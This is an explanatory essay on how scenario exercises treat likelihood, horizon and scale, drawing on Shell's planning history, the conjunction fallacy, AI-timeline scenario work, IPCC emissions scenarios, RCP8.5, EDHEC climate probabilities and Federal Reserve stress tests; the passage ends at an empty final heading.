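# How scenario exercises for advanced AI handle probability, time and scale

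## What a scenario exercise is and what it can say about likelihood, time and scale

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, based on stated assumptions. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, oil companies adopted them around 1970, and climate scientists and energy planners followed. Governments, research groups and forecasters now write them about advanced artificial intelligence. Most exercises publish several scenarios together, called a scenario set, to show a range of futures. In *The Scenario Culture*, a review of scenario work on climate, energy and insurance law, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) repeat the usual advice to limit a set to three to five scenarios. They want each scenario to be plausible, consistent and relevant to the question, and to challenge the conventional view. They also want the scenarios in a set to differ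 clearly from one another.

Scenario writers call a future "plausible" when they judge it possible enough to plan for, without giving it a numerical probability. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on software that generates scenarios, states the convention that a plausible scenario can happen but is not necessarily likely, and that all the scenarios in a set count as equally plausible.

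A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that can later be scored. "There is a 30% chance of an oil embargo by 1975" is a forecast. "Suppose that oil producers cut supply in 1975" opens a scenario, and the writer has made no mistake if no cut comes. A conditional forecast falls between the two because it applies only if a stated condition is met, as in "If producers cut supply, the price will double within a year." Scenarios contain many conditional forecasts, though writers seldom label them.

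Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, while normative scenarios describe what their authors think should happen and how to get there. The Greater London Authority's climate plan, which Wheatcroft and colleagues cite, has four normative scenarios, each a route to a carbon-neutral London by 2050. A low probability is a reason to prepare less for an exploratory scenario, unless the stakes are very high. But people may publish a normative scenario while accepting that it is unlikely as things stand, because they want to make it likelier.

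### Kahn, Wack and the refusal of probabilities

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, started the practice. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to persuade the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Kahn treated these paths as hypothetical plots, much like film synopses, so by Millett's account he had no use for probabilities.

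In the 1960s, the corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell went to Kahn to ask whether the method would work in business. Both changed it so that a scenario described a future state, with less attention to the steps that led there. Wilson's team assigned intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, while Wack's team assigned none to its futures for oil. Wilson and most of the profession later adopted Wack's practice.

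In *Scenarios*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack (1985) argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not. He said they rest on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail at the large shifts for which a company most needs warning. He reproduced a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world demand; by 1984 actual demand was far outside the forecast range. He thought better forecasters would not fix this, and that managers had to accept uncertainty and reason about it. Millett adds that probabilities were left out because they would have made the scenarios look like the forecasts that Wack was trying to wean managers off. Later practitioners added that a team can usually agree on a list of plausible futures but rarely on their odds. These reasons concern how numbers affect an audience, and none of them shows that the odds are meaningless.

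Shell's early scenario team reasoned about likelihood, with numbers where it had them, but declined to print a probability beside each scenario. Wack's first attempt, in France, crossed two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that a team judges both highly important and highly uncertain. These were whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the French state would liberalise its oil market. Wack found the resulting grid of four scenarios nearly useless for decisions. By September 1972 his team had developed a better set of six scenarios in two families. In the first family, which Wack described as the most likely outcome, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The second family assumed that enough energy would be found, and was meant to show managers how much they would have to believe for that to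 happen. One of its members, the "three miracles" scenario, needed huge oil finds in every province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance and all of them together only a very small one. (With just three provinces, if they were independent, the figure would be under 3%.)

The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Shell had expected roughly this event, but about two years later. Admirers of the method tend to emphasise that Shell foresaw the event, not that it got the date wrong, and the account comes from Wack himself, writing twelve years afterwards. He acknowledged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. From then on he aimed to change how managers pictured their business, which fits the judgement of Harvard Business Review (2013) that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the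 future.

A rival tradition kept probabilities in its scenarios. At the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation where Millett worked from 1979, analysts chose up to 24 factors and gave each two to four possible outcomes by a target year. Experts gave each outcome a starting probability, then estimated how far it would raise or lower the chance of every other outcome. A computer program used these estimates to adjust the probabilities and grouped the outcomes into scenarios by how often they occurred together. Millett counts well over 100 such projects for companies and governments. He ran many of them, so his enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but the method shows that a scenario exercise can include probabilities.

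### Three questions to ask of any exercise

A scenario exercise may express the likelihood of its scenarios as a probability, a ranking or a phrase such as "equally plausible", or it may not address likelihood at all. This determines whether anyone can later score the exercise and whether a planner can use it to set a budget.

The scenario horizon is the last date a scenario describes. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that uncertainty grows with the horizon and that plausible pathways fifty years out are extremely hard to identify. Scale covers both the unit a scenario describes, which may be a firm, a country or the world, and the size of the effects it includes. Scale matters because it affects what a decision-maker can control. For example, a British city deciding whether to build a district heating scheme cannot set the wholesale price of electricity, but it may well control the local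 subsidy for solar panels. The city would therefore treat the price as part of the scenario it must prepare for and the subsidy as one of its options. A national government might classify them differently.

*Does the scenario support a specific policy?* General scenarios cost less because many users can share one set, but they are less relevant to any single decision. An insurer worried about driverless cars has to write its own. A scenario can also be too specific, if the policy it recommends works only in that story. A policymaker needs a conclusion that is definite enough to act on and still holds after a fair number of changes to the plot.

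### Why a detailed story is less probable than it feels

Good scenarios are vivid, and vividness distorts judgements of probability in a known direction. The rule at stake is the simplest in the subject. If A and B are two events, the probability that both happen cannot exceed the probability that B happens, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. In their best-known problem, students read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who is outspoken and concerned with social justice. They then chose the more probable of two statements: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second.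 When a new group of 119 rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% rated the longer one higher. The experimenters ran this second test in case the first group had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", a reading that makes little sense when the statements are rated separately.

A result from a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 is more worrying for scenario writers. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even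 though both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Students made the same error with a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people in North America, estimating 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by a Californian earthquake. The forecasters' estimates were very low, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the error would be for likelier events. Nobody in these tests saw both versions, but readers of a published scenario also see only the detailed version, with no plain one to compare it with.

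Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how coherent a story is, or how strongly the cause would produce the effect, and use that judgment in place of probability. They agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that anyone who uses them as the main way to assess probabilities can be badly wrong. Changing how a question is asked can reduce the error. In a question about heart attacks among men of different ages, 65% of respondents who answered in percentages broke the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. The figure fell to 25% when respondents answered in numbers of men out of 100, and to 11% when they also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

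A story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely given that all the earlier steps have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A reader who finds every step plausible will probably believe the whole story, even though the odds are nearly two to one against it. If each step is 80% likely, the probability drops to about 11%. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps because one development often makes the next more likely. A critic who multiplies the stand-alone probabilities will therefore usually get a figure that is too low.

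The same calculation is easy to misuse against scenarios, because it gives the probability of one exact path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. A flood, for example, can happen without an earthquake. Doubt about step six of a scenario therefore lowers the probability of the ending by less than it lowers the probability of the whole scenario. How much less depends on how many other routes exist.

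### The most likely year and the median year

Dates hide a related trap. Suppose that forecasters give an event the following chances, with none before 2027 and no later single year above 8%:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 12% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The modal year, the most likely one, is 2027. The median year, by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is 2030. Both summarize the same beliefs. An author who wants to tell the most likely version of the story will set the event in 2027, even while thinking there is an 80% chance that it won't happen that year. A reader who takes that date as the author's central expectation will be three years too early. Readers of *AI 2027*, a dated story with a probability model behind it, need to know whether the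 year in its title is a mode or a median. For policy, the right-hand column is the useful one because it gives probabilities that neither year does. For example, if a government's new regulator won't open until the end of 2028, there is a 37% chance that it will open too late.

### The case for scenarios in AI strategy, and the reply

Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI, has made the fullest argument that this field in particular needs scenarios, based on the weaknesses of forecasting. AI experts disagree widely, and in a large survey their answers shifted so much with the wording of the questions that the researchers who ran it warned against treating even the averages as a guide to the truth. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but nothing similar to the arrival of transformative AI has happened before. In a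 2019 tournament of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the predictions narrowly beat chance. An analysis of other AI questions there found better results, though it also found that those questions were harder to predict than most. Combining subject expertise with forecasting skill did not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, debate existential risks for months, and their estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

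In its 2024 research agenda, Convergence Analysis proposed exploring many possible AI futures and then testing strategies against all of them. The group presented this as a complement to forecasting, worth pursuing because forecasts might never become good enough to rely on.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one the group draws. When experts disagree, many of them must be wrong, which is a good reason to distrust any one of them. But a planner can also learn from the disagreement how wide the range of serious opinion is. And scenario writers consult much the same experts to decide which futures are plausible, but no one later scores how well they chose.

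Planners may also have to judge likelihood when they use the scenarios. An illustrative grid from Convergence Analysis combines three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, with three levels of difficulty in making such systems safe. The timelines are business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. Considering the two factors together is useful because a later arrival might seem better in general but be worse if safety turns out to be easy. But a strategy that succeeds in all nine scenarios is unlikely, and Convergence Analysis concedes that planners will then have to decide which subset of scenarios is more likely. More factors make this harder. Hua and Belfield, who examined whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, chose factors with 486 possible combinations and ended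 up assessing the law against one factor at a time.

Readers form their own estimates of likelihood even when a scenario exercise gives no probabilities. Millett found that executives and scenario teams drift towards the futures that interest them most, which tend to be those that suit the company's culture or hopes. Stating a probability at least forces someone to defend that preference. Wheatcroft and colleagues add that calling scenarios "equally plausible" suggests that none deserves more weight than another, and that anyone who leaves out a scenario because it seems unlikely has already judged its likelihood without telling readers.

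According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, nobody can assign precise probabilities in turbulent conditions. That is surely right under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or even the list of outcomes. Wheatcroft and colleagues point to two further obstacles. A handful of scenarios rarely covers everything that could happen, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. And where the reader can influence the outcome, as a government can, the probability depends on what the reader does next.

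These objections apply mainly to precise probabilities for detailed stories. They are much weaker against rankings, probabilities conditional on a named policy, and rough probability ranges for broad classes of futures, such as "AGI before 2035". Climate scientists have already had this dispute over the emissions scenarios that governments use to plan for the rest of the century.

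## Climate: the dispute over probabilities for emissions scenarios

To project warming, climate modellers need figures for future emissions, which depend on population, economic growth, technology and politics decades ahead. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 emissions scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). The scenarios came from six modelling groups and all ran to 2100.

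*Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) describes how a writing team first composed four storylines, or verbal sketches of how the century might go. They differ in how far the world globalises and in whether economic or environmental aims come first. The team then chose population and economic output figures to suit each storyline, and the modelling groups used them to calculate energy use, land use and emissions. Scenarios that share a storyline form a family. In the A1 family, the economy grows very fast, population grows little and new technology spreads quickly. The A2 world is divided, with high population growth and slower technical change. B1 has the same low population growth as A1 but shifts towards services and clean technology, while B2 relies on local solutions and has moderate population growth.

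Annual emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) grow fivefold over the century at the top of the range and end below their starting level at the bottom. The IPCC used 35 of the scenarios and the known uncertainties in climate models to estimate that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C in a hundred years. None of the scenarios includes new policies against climate change, because one purpose of the set was to show what might happen without them.

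### Why the IPCC gave no likelihoods

The IPCC assigned no probabilities to its scenarios and told users that none was the most likely, "central" or "best-guess" one. It asked them to work with more than one scenario family. It called each family and group of scenarios "equally sound" because each was consistent with its own storyline, but a coherent story can still be very unlikely.

The IPCC also warned against assuming that the levels of emissions that appeared most often in published scenarios were the most likely. Its staff had collected these scenarios, and it noted that many of the researchers who wrote them had used an earlier IPCC scenario, IS92a, as their reference. A level of emissions might therefore be common in the literature because researchers had copied it.

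The results gave another reason for caution. Scenarios in the A1 family share the same main assumptions about population and the economy, yet their emissions cover most of the range in the literature, depending on which energy technologies come to dominate. Very different scenarios can also produce similar emissions. The main A1 scenario with a balanced energy mix reaches 13.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, and the main B2 scenario reaches 13.7 billion. So even knowing the world's future population and income would not be enough to predict emissions. This is a better argument for using a wide probability distribution than for not assigning probabilities at all.

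### The exchange of 2001

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that a society cannot decide how to combat warming until it has assessed how likely the warming is. If experts declined to give probabilities, every policymaker and user of the scenarios would make up their own, and he thought the experts' judgement would be better. O'Neill also cites Webster and colleagues, who went further in 2002, arguing that someone will always assign the probabilities, so the only open questions are who does it and when. Specialists in eliciting judgements at least know how to correct for some common biases.

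Two months later, two members of the SRES team replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and stop trying to guess the most likely one. They argued that social choices are unlike physical quantities because nobody can rerun the century and count how often people choose coal. They also thought that assigning probabilities to scenarios was unmanageable, because an analyst would need probability distributions for population, economic growth, technology, farming and diet, and then probabilities for how all of these interact. They warned that anyone who claimed to have done this risked the "dismissal of uncertainty in favour of spuriously constructed 'expert' opinion".

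But the SRES team had already made many such judgements. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, point out that the team ruled out some combinations, such as zero economic growth with rapid technological change, because it judged that the factors depend on one another. Ruling out a combination amounts to giving it a probability close to zero. The team also included several scenarios in which income per head grows by more than 3% a year for a century in some regions, though the historical record that Schenk and Lensink consulted shows no such rate over even half a century. A reader told only that the scenarios were "equally sound" would not learn that some required a much larger break with the past than others.

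Schneider's prediction about users came true almost at once. O'Neill describes how Wigley and Raper gave every SRES scenario the same probability in 2001 so that they could calculate probabilities for global temperature. Equal weighting makes the likelihood of a scenario family depend on how many times the modelling groups ran it, so a family with twice as many scenarios as another counts as twice as likely. The runs were not independent either, since 26 of the 40 used common assumptions about population and economic output, according to the IPCC. Other users singled out one scenario. Schenk and Lensink found that some SRES authors treated B2 as the usual course of events, while an outside writer took the most fossil-heavy version of A1 as "business as usual".

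### Sorting the uncertainties

Nakicenovic later took a more precise position with Lempert and other colleagues in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They accept probabilities for many of the physical quantities in climate models. Their main example is climate sensitivity, how much the world eventually warms if the CO2 in the air doubles. Researchers can run a simple climate model with many different sensitivities, compare each run with the temperature record since 1856, and work out which values fit best. Climate sensitivity has one true value, and more data should narrow the estimate.

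They find the same methods much less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions. These forces affect one another and may change over time, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. Probabilities based on past trends, or on how often different models agree, would then be a poor foundation for policy.

The essay also distinguishes two uses of probability. One is to make a claim about the world, for example that the true climate sensitivity is more likely to be 2.5 °C than 4.5 °C. The other is to summarise what a choice depends on. Suppose an analyst finds that policy A beats policy B whenever sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5 °C than below it. Two officials who disagree about the exact odds can both use this result, since each only has to judge whether sensitivity is more likely than not to exceed 3.5 °C. Lempert and colleagues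 would start from the available policies, look for the futures in which each one fails, and then ask how likely those futures would have to be to change the decision. This is the idea behind robust decision making, which looks for policies that do acceptably well across many futures. They admit that it also involves a lot of subjective judgement, because someone has to choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare.

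O’Neill's compromise was to keep the storylines without probabilities and to assign probabilities inside each one. An expert may have no idea whether the world will globalise. But if told to assume that trade barriers fall, the same expert can say something useful about economic growth. For some outcome E, such as emissions above a given level in 2100, and storylines s, the rules of probability give:

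P(E) = Σ P(E given s) × P(s)

O’Neill's method estimates the first term on the right and leaves the second blank. That is more useful than it may look, because P(E) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities. Suppose experts put the chance of very high emissions at 80% in the A2 world, 50% in A1, 20% in B2 and 5% in B1. If the four storylines between them cover everything that could happen, the overall chance must lie somewhere between 5% and 80%, whatever weights the reader prefers. A policy that makes sense at both ends of that range needs no further argument about the storylines. (These four figures are invented; the range could easily be narrower or wider.)

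O'Neill tested the method on population. He turned the SRES team's descriptions of fertility, death rates and migration in each storyline into probability distributions, then generated a range of population outcomes for each storyline. He multiplied these populations by the emissions per person in the SRES scenarios, a step he called an obvious oversimplification. One benefit of the method is that anyone can check whether a published scenario is typical or extreme for its storyline.

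The compromise did not settle the dispute. In its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2007) set out both positions and said that the weighting of different futures was still a matter of considerable debate.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate scientists later replaced the SRES scenarios with four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each describes a path for greenhouse gases in the air, and its number is the extra energy the Earth takes in by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 is the highest. Its designers meant it as a high-emissions case, but Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that people frequently called it "business as usual", which suggests that it is the likely outcome if governments do little. A sizeable share of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on it, and researchers had begun to criticise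 its assumptions, especially a dramatic expansion in coal use.

In *Emissions*, a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. A baseline that is too high exaggerates the damage from doing nothing. It also exaggerates the cost of meeting a target because, as O’Neill had noted, a given target is much harder to reach in a high-emissions world.

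Some climate scientists objected. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, connected the commentary with an earlier article in which Hausfather had put warming under business as usual at about 3 °C, rather than the 3 to 5 °C usually cited from IPCC projections. A newspaper opinion piece highly dismissive of rapid emissions cuts had relied on that article. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the last IPCC report had already suggested, but did not find the point very substantive.

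A more technical defence came from Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions in RCP8.5 were within 1% of the historical total, and that it was the best match of the four pathways up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. But both RCP8.5 and the nearest lower pathway miss the International Energy Agency's projection of existing policies by a wide margin. By 2050, RCP8.5 has about 235 billion tonnes too much CO2, and the lower pathway has about 386 billion too little. Newer pathways fill that gap, and two of the middle ones fit near-term emissions much better than the highest one does. The match with history is also weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways had not moved far apart by 2020.

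The episode supports Schneider's case for assigning probabilities. Nobody had published a probability for RCP8.5, and a large part of the field came to treat it as the expected future. A published probability might not have prevented this, since people ignore numbers as well as caveats, but it would have given critics a specific estimate to correct much earlier.

Whether a planner should drop the highest emissions pathways depends on the decision being made. *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, compares two kinds of user. A harbour authority deciding how high to build its walls has no control over global emissions, so it may reasonably assume that alarming changes in the climate will push governments to act, and leave out the most extreme pathways. Governments deciding together whether to cut emissions cannot do the same. They would contradict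 themselves if they left out the high pathways because they expected strong climate policy, then concluded from the milder pathways that strong policy was unnecessary. The same caution applies to RCP8.5 today, to the extent that climate policy made it unlikely.

### The EDHEC method

Investors want probabilities because an asset's price depends on its expected future income, which can't be calculated without them. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) try to supply them in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, published by the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school. They think the hard part is predicting how quickly governments will cut emissions.

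The EDHEC team starts from the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary damage done by one more tonne of emissions and, in theory, the right level for a carbon tax. An earlier survey had collected 5,905 estimates from 207 papers. Some were absurd, and the largest implied a tax bill far greater than world output. The team gives full weight to estimates up to a realistic limit. One option is to set that limit where the total tax would equal world spending on health care. Above the limit the weight falls, reaching zero where the tax would take all of world output. The weighted average is about $157 per tonne of carbon.

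Governments have not followed this advice. The team estimates the effective price at $50 to $70 per tonne of carbon, between a third and a half of what economists recommend. It bases this estimate on the price of traded emission permits and a generous assumption about how much of the world's emissions they will cover. The team then scales down the economists' distribution so that its average equals the price polluters actually pay.

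A second route ignores the economists. It assumes only that the carbon cost s lies between zero and the upper limit and that its average equals today's price. The distribution that adds the least further information, known as the maximum-entropy distribution, is then an exponential one:

p(s) = K × e^(−λs)

The constant λ sets the average and K makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The formula allows high carbon prices, but the higher the price, the less likely it is.

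The next step converts either distribution into a distribution of how fast emissions fall. The team ran a model of the economy and the climate under many assumptions and found a tight relation between the carbon cost and the speed of abatement, expressed as a single number, κ (kappa). For costs up to $200 per tonne of CO2, κ is roughly 0.000428 × cost, so a cost of $100 gives a speed of about 0.043 a year. A speed of 0.11 would decarbonise 70% of the economy within ten years. The team then ran its model for twenty speeds spread across the distribution, combined them with a range of climate models, and averaged the results.

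The paper puts the chance of keeping warming in 2100 to 1.5 °C at a few per cent at most, and considers even 2 °C very unlikely. Its figures for the middle of the distribution are less consistent. The summary gives median warming of around 2.75 °C and a 35–40% chance of more than 3 °C, but the results section puts the median at 2.9 to 3.0 °C. A median of 3.0 °C would mean a 50% chance of exceeding 3 °C.

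The team also applied the method to seven scenarios that the forecasting company Oxford Economics had published without probabilities. They adjusted their model to behave like the company's, then looked for the scenario weights that best reproduced the model's averages for output, emissions and temperature, and how these move together.

| Oxford Economics scenario | CO2 emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2050 (°C) | Probability from Rebonato and colleagues |
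|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Catastrophe | 53.5 | 2.28 | 57.5% |
| Climate Distress | 44.1 | 2.12 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 32.8 | 1.94 | 5.0% |
| Net Zero | 1.1 | 1.65 | 1.0% |
| Net Zero Transformation | 0.3 | 1.64 | 1.0% |
| Delayed Transition | −0.3 | 1.72 | 0.4% |
| Low Demand | 10.9 | 1.64 | 0.1% |

The seven stories have to share 100% between them, so each one's probability also covers the unwritten futures near it. The 57.5% in the first row is therefore the chance of Climate Catastrophe or a future close to it. Rebonato and colleagues say that some intermediate scenarios would have drawn probability away from the top two rows. Even so, Baseline, which assumes that current policies continue, gets an oddly low 5%. This seems to be because the weights imply an average abatement speed of about 0.007 a year, which falls between the speeds for Climate Catastrophe (0.0001) and Climate Distress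 (0.012) and is much slower than Baseline's 0.028.

The results therefore depend heavily on the carbon price as a measure of what governments do. A price leaves out building codes, bans and support for clean energy, so it may understate the effort. The team is reassured that its two routes give similar temperatures, but a good deal of that agreement comes from forcing both to have the same average price. When the team changes that price, the lower end of the temperature range moves noticeably but the upper end moves little. The finding that 1.5 °C is unlikely deserves more trust than any single figure in the table. The median is also close to the 3 °C that Mann attributed to Hausfather, which is somewhat reassuring because the two figures were obtained so differently.

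The exercise also shows what a scenario set leaves out. In the Oxford Economics set, low temperatures always come with high economic growth, so nobody who relies on it will consider a world that stays cool because its economy has stagnated. Rebonato and colleagues note something similar about the pathways that climate scientists now use. A modeller pairs a social storyline with a level of warming and raises a carbon tax until the two fit. Some pairs never fit, which amounts to treating them as impossible. Others fit only when the modeller pushes the settings to their limits, and these scenarios are published without a warning.

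The EDHEC team partly concedes Grubler and Nakicenovic's worry about human choice. It assumes that governments will go on ignoring economists, as they have for forty years, and hopes that publishing the resulting probabilities will help to prove them wrong. A bank can use such a forecast as it stands, but a government has to remember that its own behaviour is one of the inputs.

### Fixing the dates and the scale

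Climate scenario writers have been much stricter about time and scale than about likelihood. The SRES scenarios all end in 2100, and each gives emissions as numbers over time. The IPCC adjusted them to start from the same figures for 1990 and 2000, and assigned the emissions to locations on a world map. Two laboratories can therefore run the same scenario through different climate models and know that any difference in the results comes from the models.

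The IPCC cautioned that modelling tools designed for a whole century are less suitable for developments over a decade or less, the period most ministers care about. The right horizon depends on the question. As the argument over RCP8.5 showed, a pathway might be good enough for a study of 2040 but misleading for one of 2100.

Geographic scale caused a public dispute over the SRES scenarios. Castles and Henderson criticized the SRES team for comparing rich and poor countries at market exchange rates, which they said made poor countries look too poor at the start and so exaggerated their later growth. Nakicenovic and colleagues (2003), in *IPCC SRES Revisited*, replied that the IPCC had published figures for only four world regions, and that the critics were attacking country figures from unfinished work outside the report. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that the exchange-rate issue later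 proved to have an insignificant effect on emissions. Still, people clearly wanted country figures, which they could not get from the four regional ones.

The usual solution is for local users to add to a shared set of global scenarios. A reservoir planner may need monthly rain and snow for one river basin, while a sea wall designer needs storm surge heights. Neither has the resources to model the world's climate, so *Global-Change Scenarios* recommends that specialists produce the common scenarios centrally and that local teams extend them. Ebi, in *Overview of a new scenario framework for climate change research*, describes a later effort of this kind, with linked scenarios for the world, regions and sectors of the economy.

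The dispute over probabilities for emissions scenarios may matter less at the scale of a single river basin. The IPCC cites a study by Wilby and Harris of low flows in the River Thames, which combined several emissions scenarios, climate models, methods of scaling the models' results down to the basin, and settings for the river model. Differences between the climate models were the largest source of uncertainty. Agreed probabilities for the emissions scenarios would have left a water company on the Thames with most of its uncertainty about low flows.

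## Banking and electricity: scenarios written for one decision

Climate scientists publish emissions scenarios for anyone who can use them, but the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, writes a recession scenario each year mainly to help decide how much capital each large bank must hold. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Fed does not say how likely its recession is, yet the exercise gives each bank a specific number that helps set its capital requirement.

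The practice dates from the financial crisis. In early 2009 the large banks could not give credible estimates of their mortgage losses, so investors assumed the worst. Regulators imagined a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected and estimated what 19 institutions would lose in it. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) recalls that ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion and that nine found private investors within six months. Barr was at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor.

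### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) sets out a baseline and a "severely adverse" scenario. Both cover the 13 quarters from the start of 2026 to the first quarter of 2029 and give values for 28 variables, such as growth, interest rates and exchange rates. The severe scenario begins when investors suddenly become less willing to take risks. Share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to a peak of 10% in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. The Fed says neither scenario is its forecast, although the baseline closely follows the average of private forecasters' projections.

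To turn this scenario into a requirement, the Fed collects detailed data from each bank on what it owns and whom it has lent to. It feeds the data and the scenario into its own models, which estimate the bank's losses, revenues and expenses. For banks that trade heavily, the Fed adds a sudden shock to market prices and the failure of their largest trading partner. The scenario lasts three years, but the Fed projects losses over only two.

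The models then show how far the bank's capital ratio would fall. This ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The Fed adds a year's planned dividends to the fall, and the total is the bank's "stress capital buffer", which cannot be lower than 2.5%. The bank must hold this buffer on top of a fixed minimum, which a 2024 speech republished by the BIS, a bank for central banks, gives as 4.5%. Here is the calculation for two invented banks:

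| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio before the recession | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Lowest ratio during the recession | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| Fall, in percentage points | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| A year's planned dividends | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fall plus dividends | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Stress capital buffer (at least 2.5%) | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Requirement, with the 4.5% minimum | 8.5% | 7.0% |

Bank A owns riskier assets, so the same recession costs it more and it must hold more capital. (The biggest banks also pay a surcharge for their importance to the financial system.)

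In June 2026 the test projected $708 billion of losses, and all 32 banks stayed above their capital minimum (Wolak, 2026, *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*). Unusually, the results did not change any bank's buffer. The Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that the public could first comment on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Governor Barr dissented because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' current risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

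The scenario describes whole economies, but the results are for single firms. The test leaves out an effect between those two scales, the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together.

### Severity in place of probability

The Fed uses the past to decide how bad the recession should be. It builds the scenario with economic models calibrated to historical data, and it has "guides" that limit the values of important variables. The best-known guide requires unemployment to peak at 10% or more. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and passed 14% in April 2020, so the scenario is severe but not the worst that can happen.

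A fixed minimum for the peak makes the test harder in good times. Unemployment has to rise by 5.5 points to reach 10% if it starts at 4.5%, but by only 3 points if it starts at 7%. The Fed wants this effect because during a boom borrowers look safer than they are. In 2025 it proposed to revise the guides for unemployment and house prices and to add guides for seven more variables, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

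A bank can comply with the resulting requirement without any view on the odds of a recession, but the Fed needs some view of them to set the standard. Capital is costly for banks to hold and its benefits come mainly in bad years, so the choice between a 10% and a 12% peak depends on how often such years come. The comparison with past recessions gives a rough answer, so the Fed never has to defend a precise figure that nobody could verify.

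The severity of the test also depends on the models, so estimates of what the same recession would cost banks can differ by billions of dollars. The Fed proposed new models in October 2025. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, calculated that three of them would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to around $115 billion of capital. The Board expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

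### One recession, known in advance

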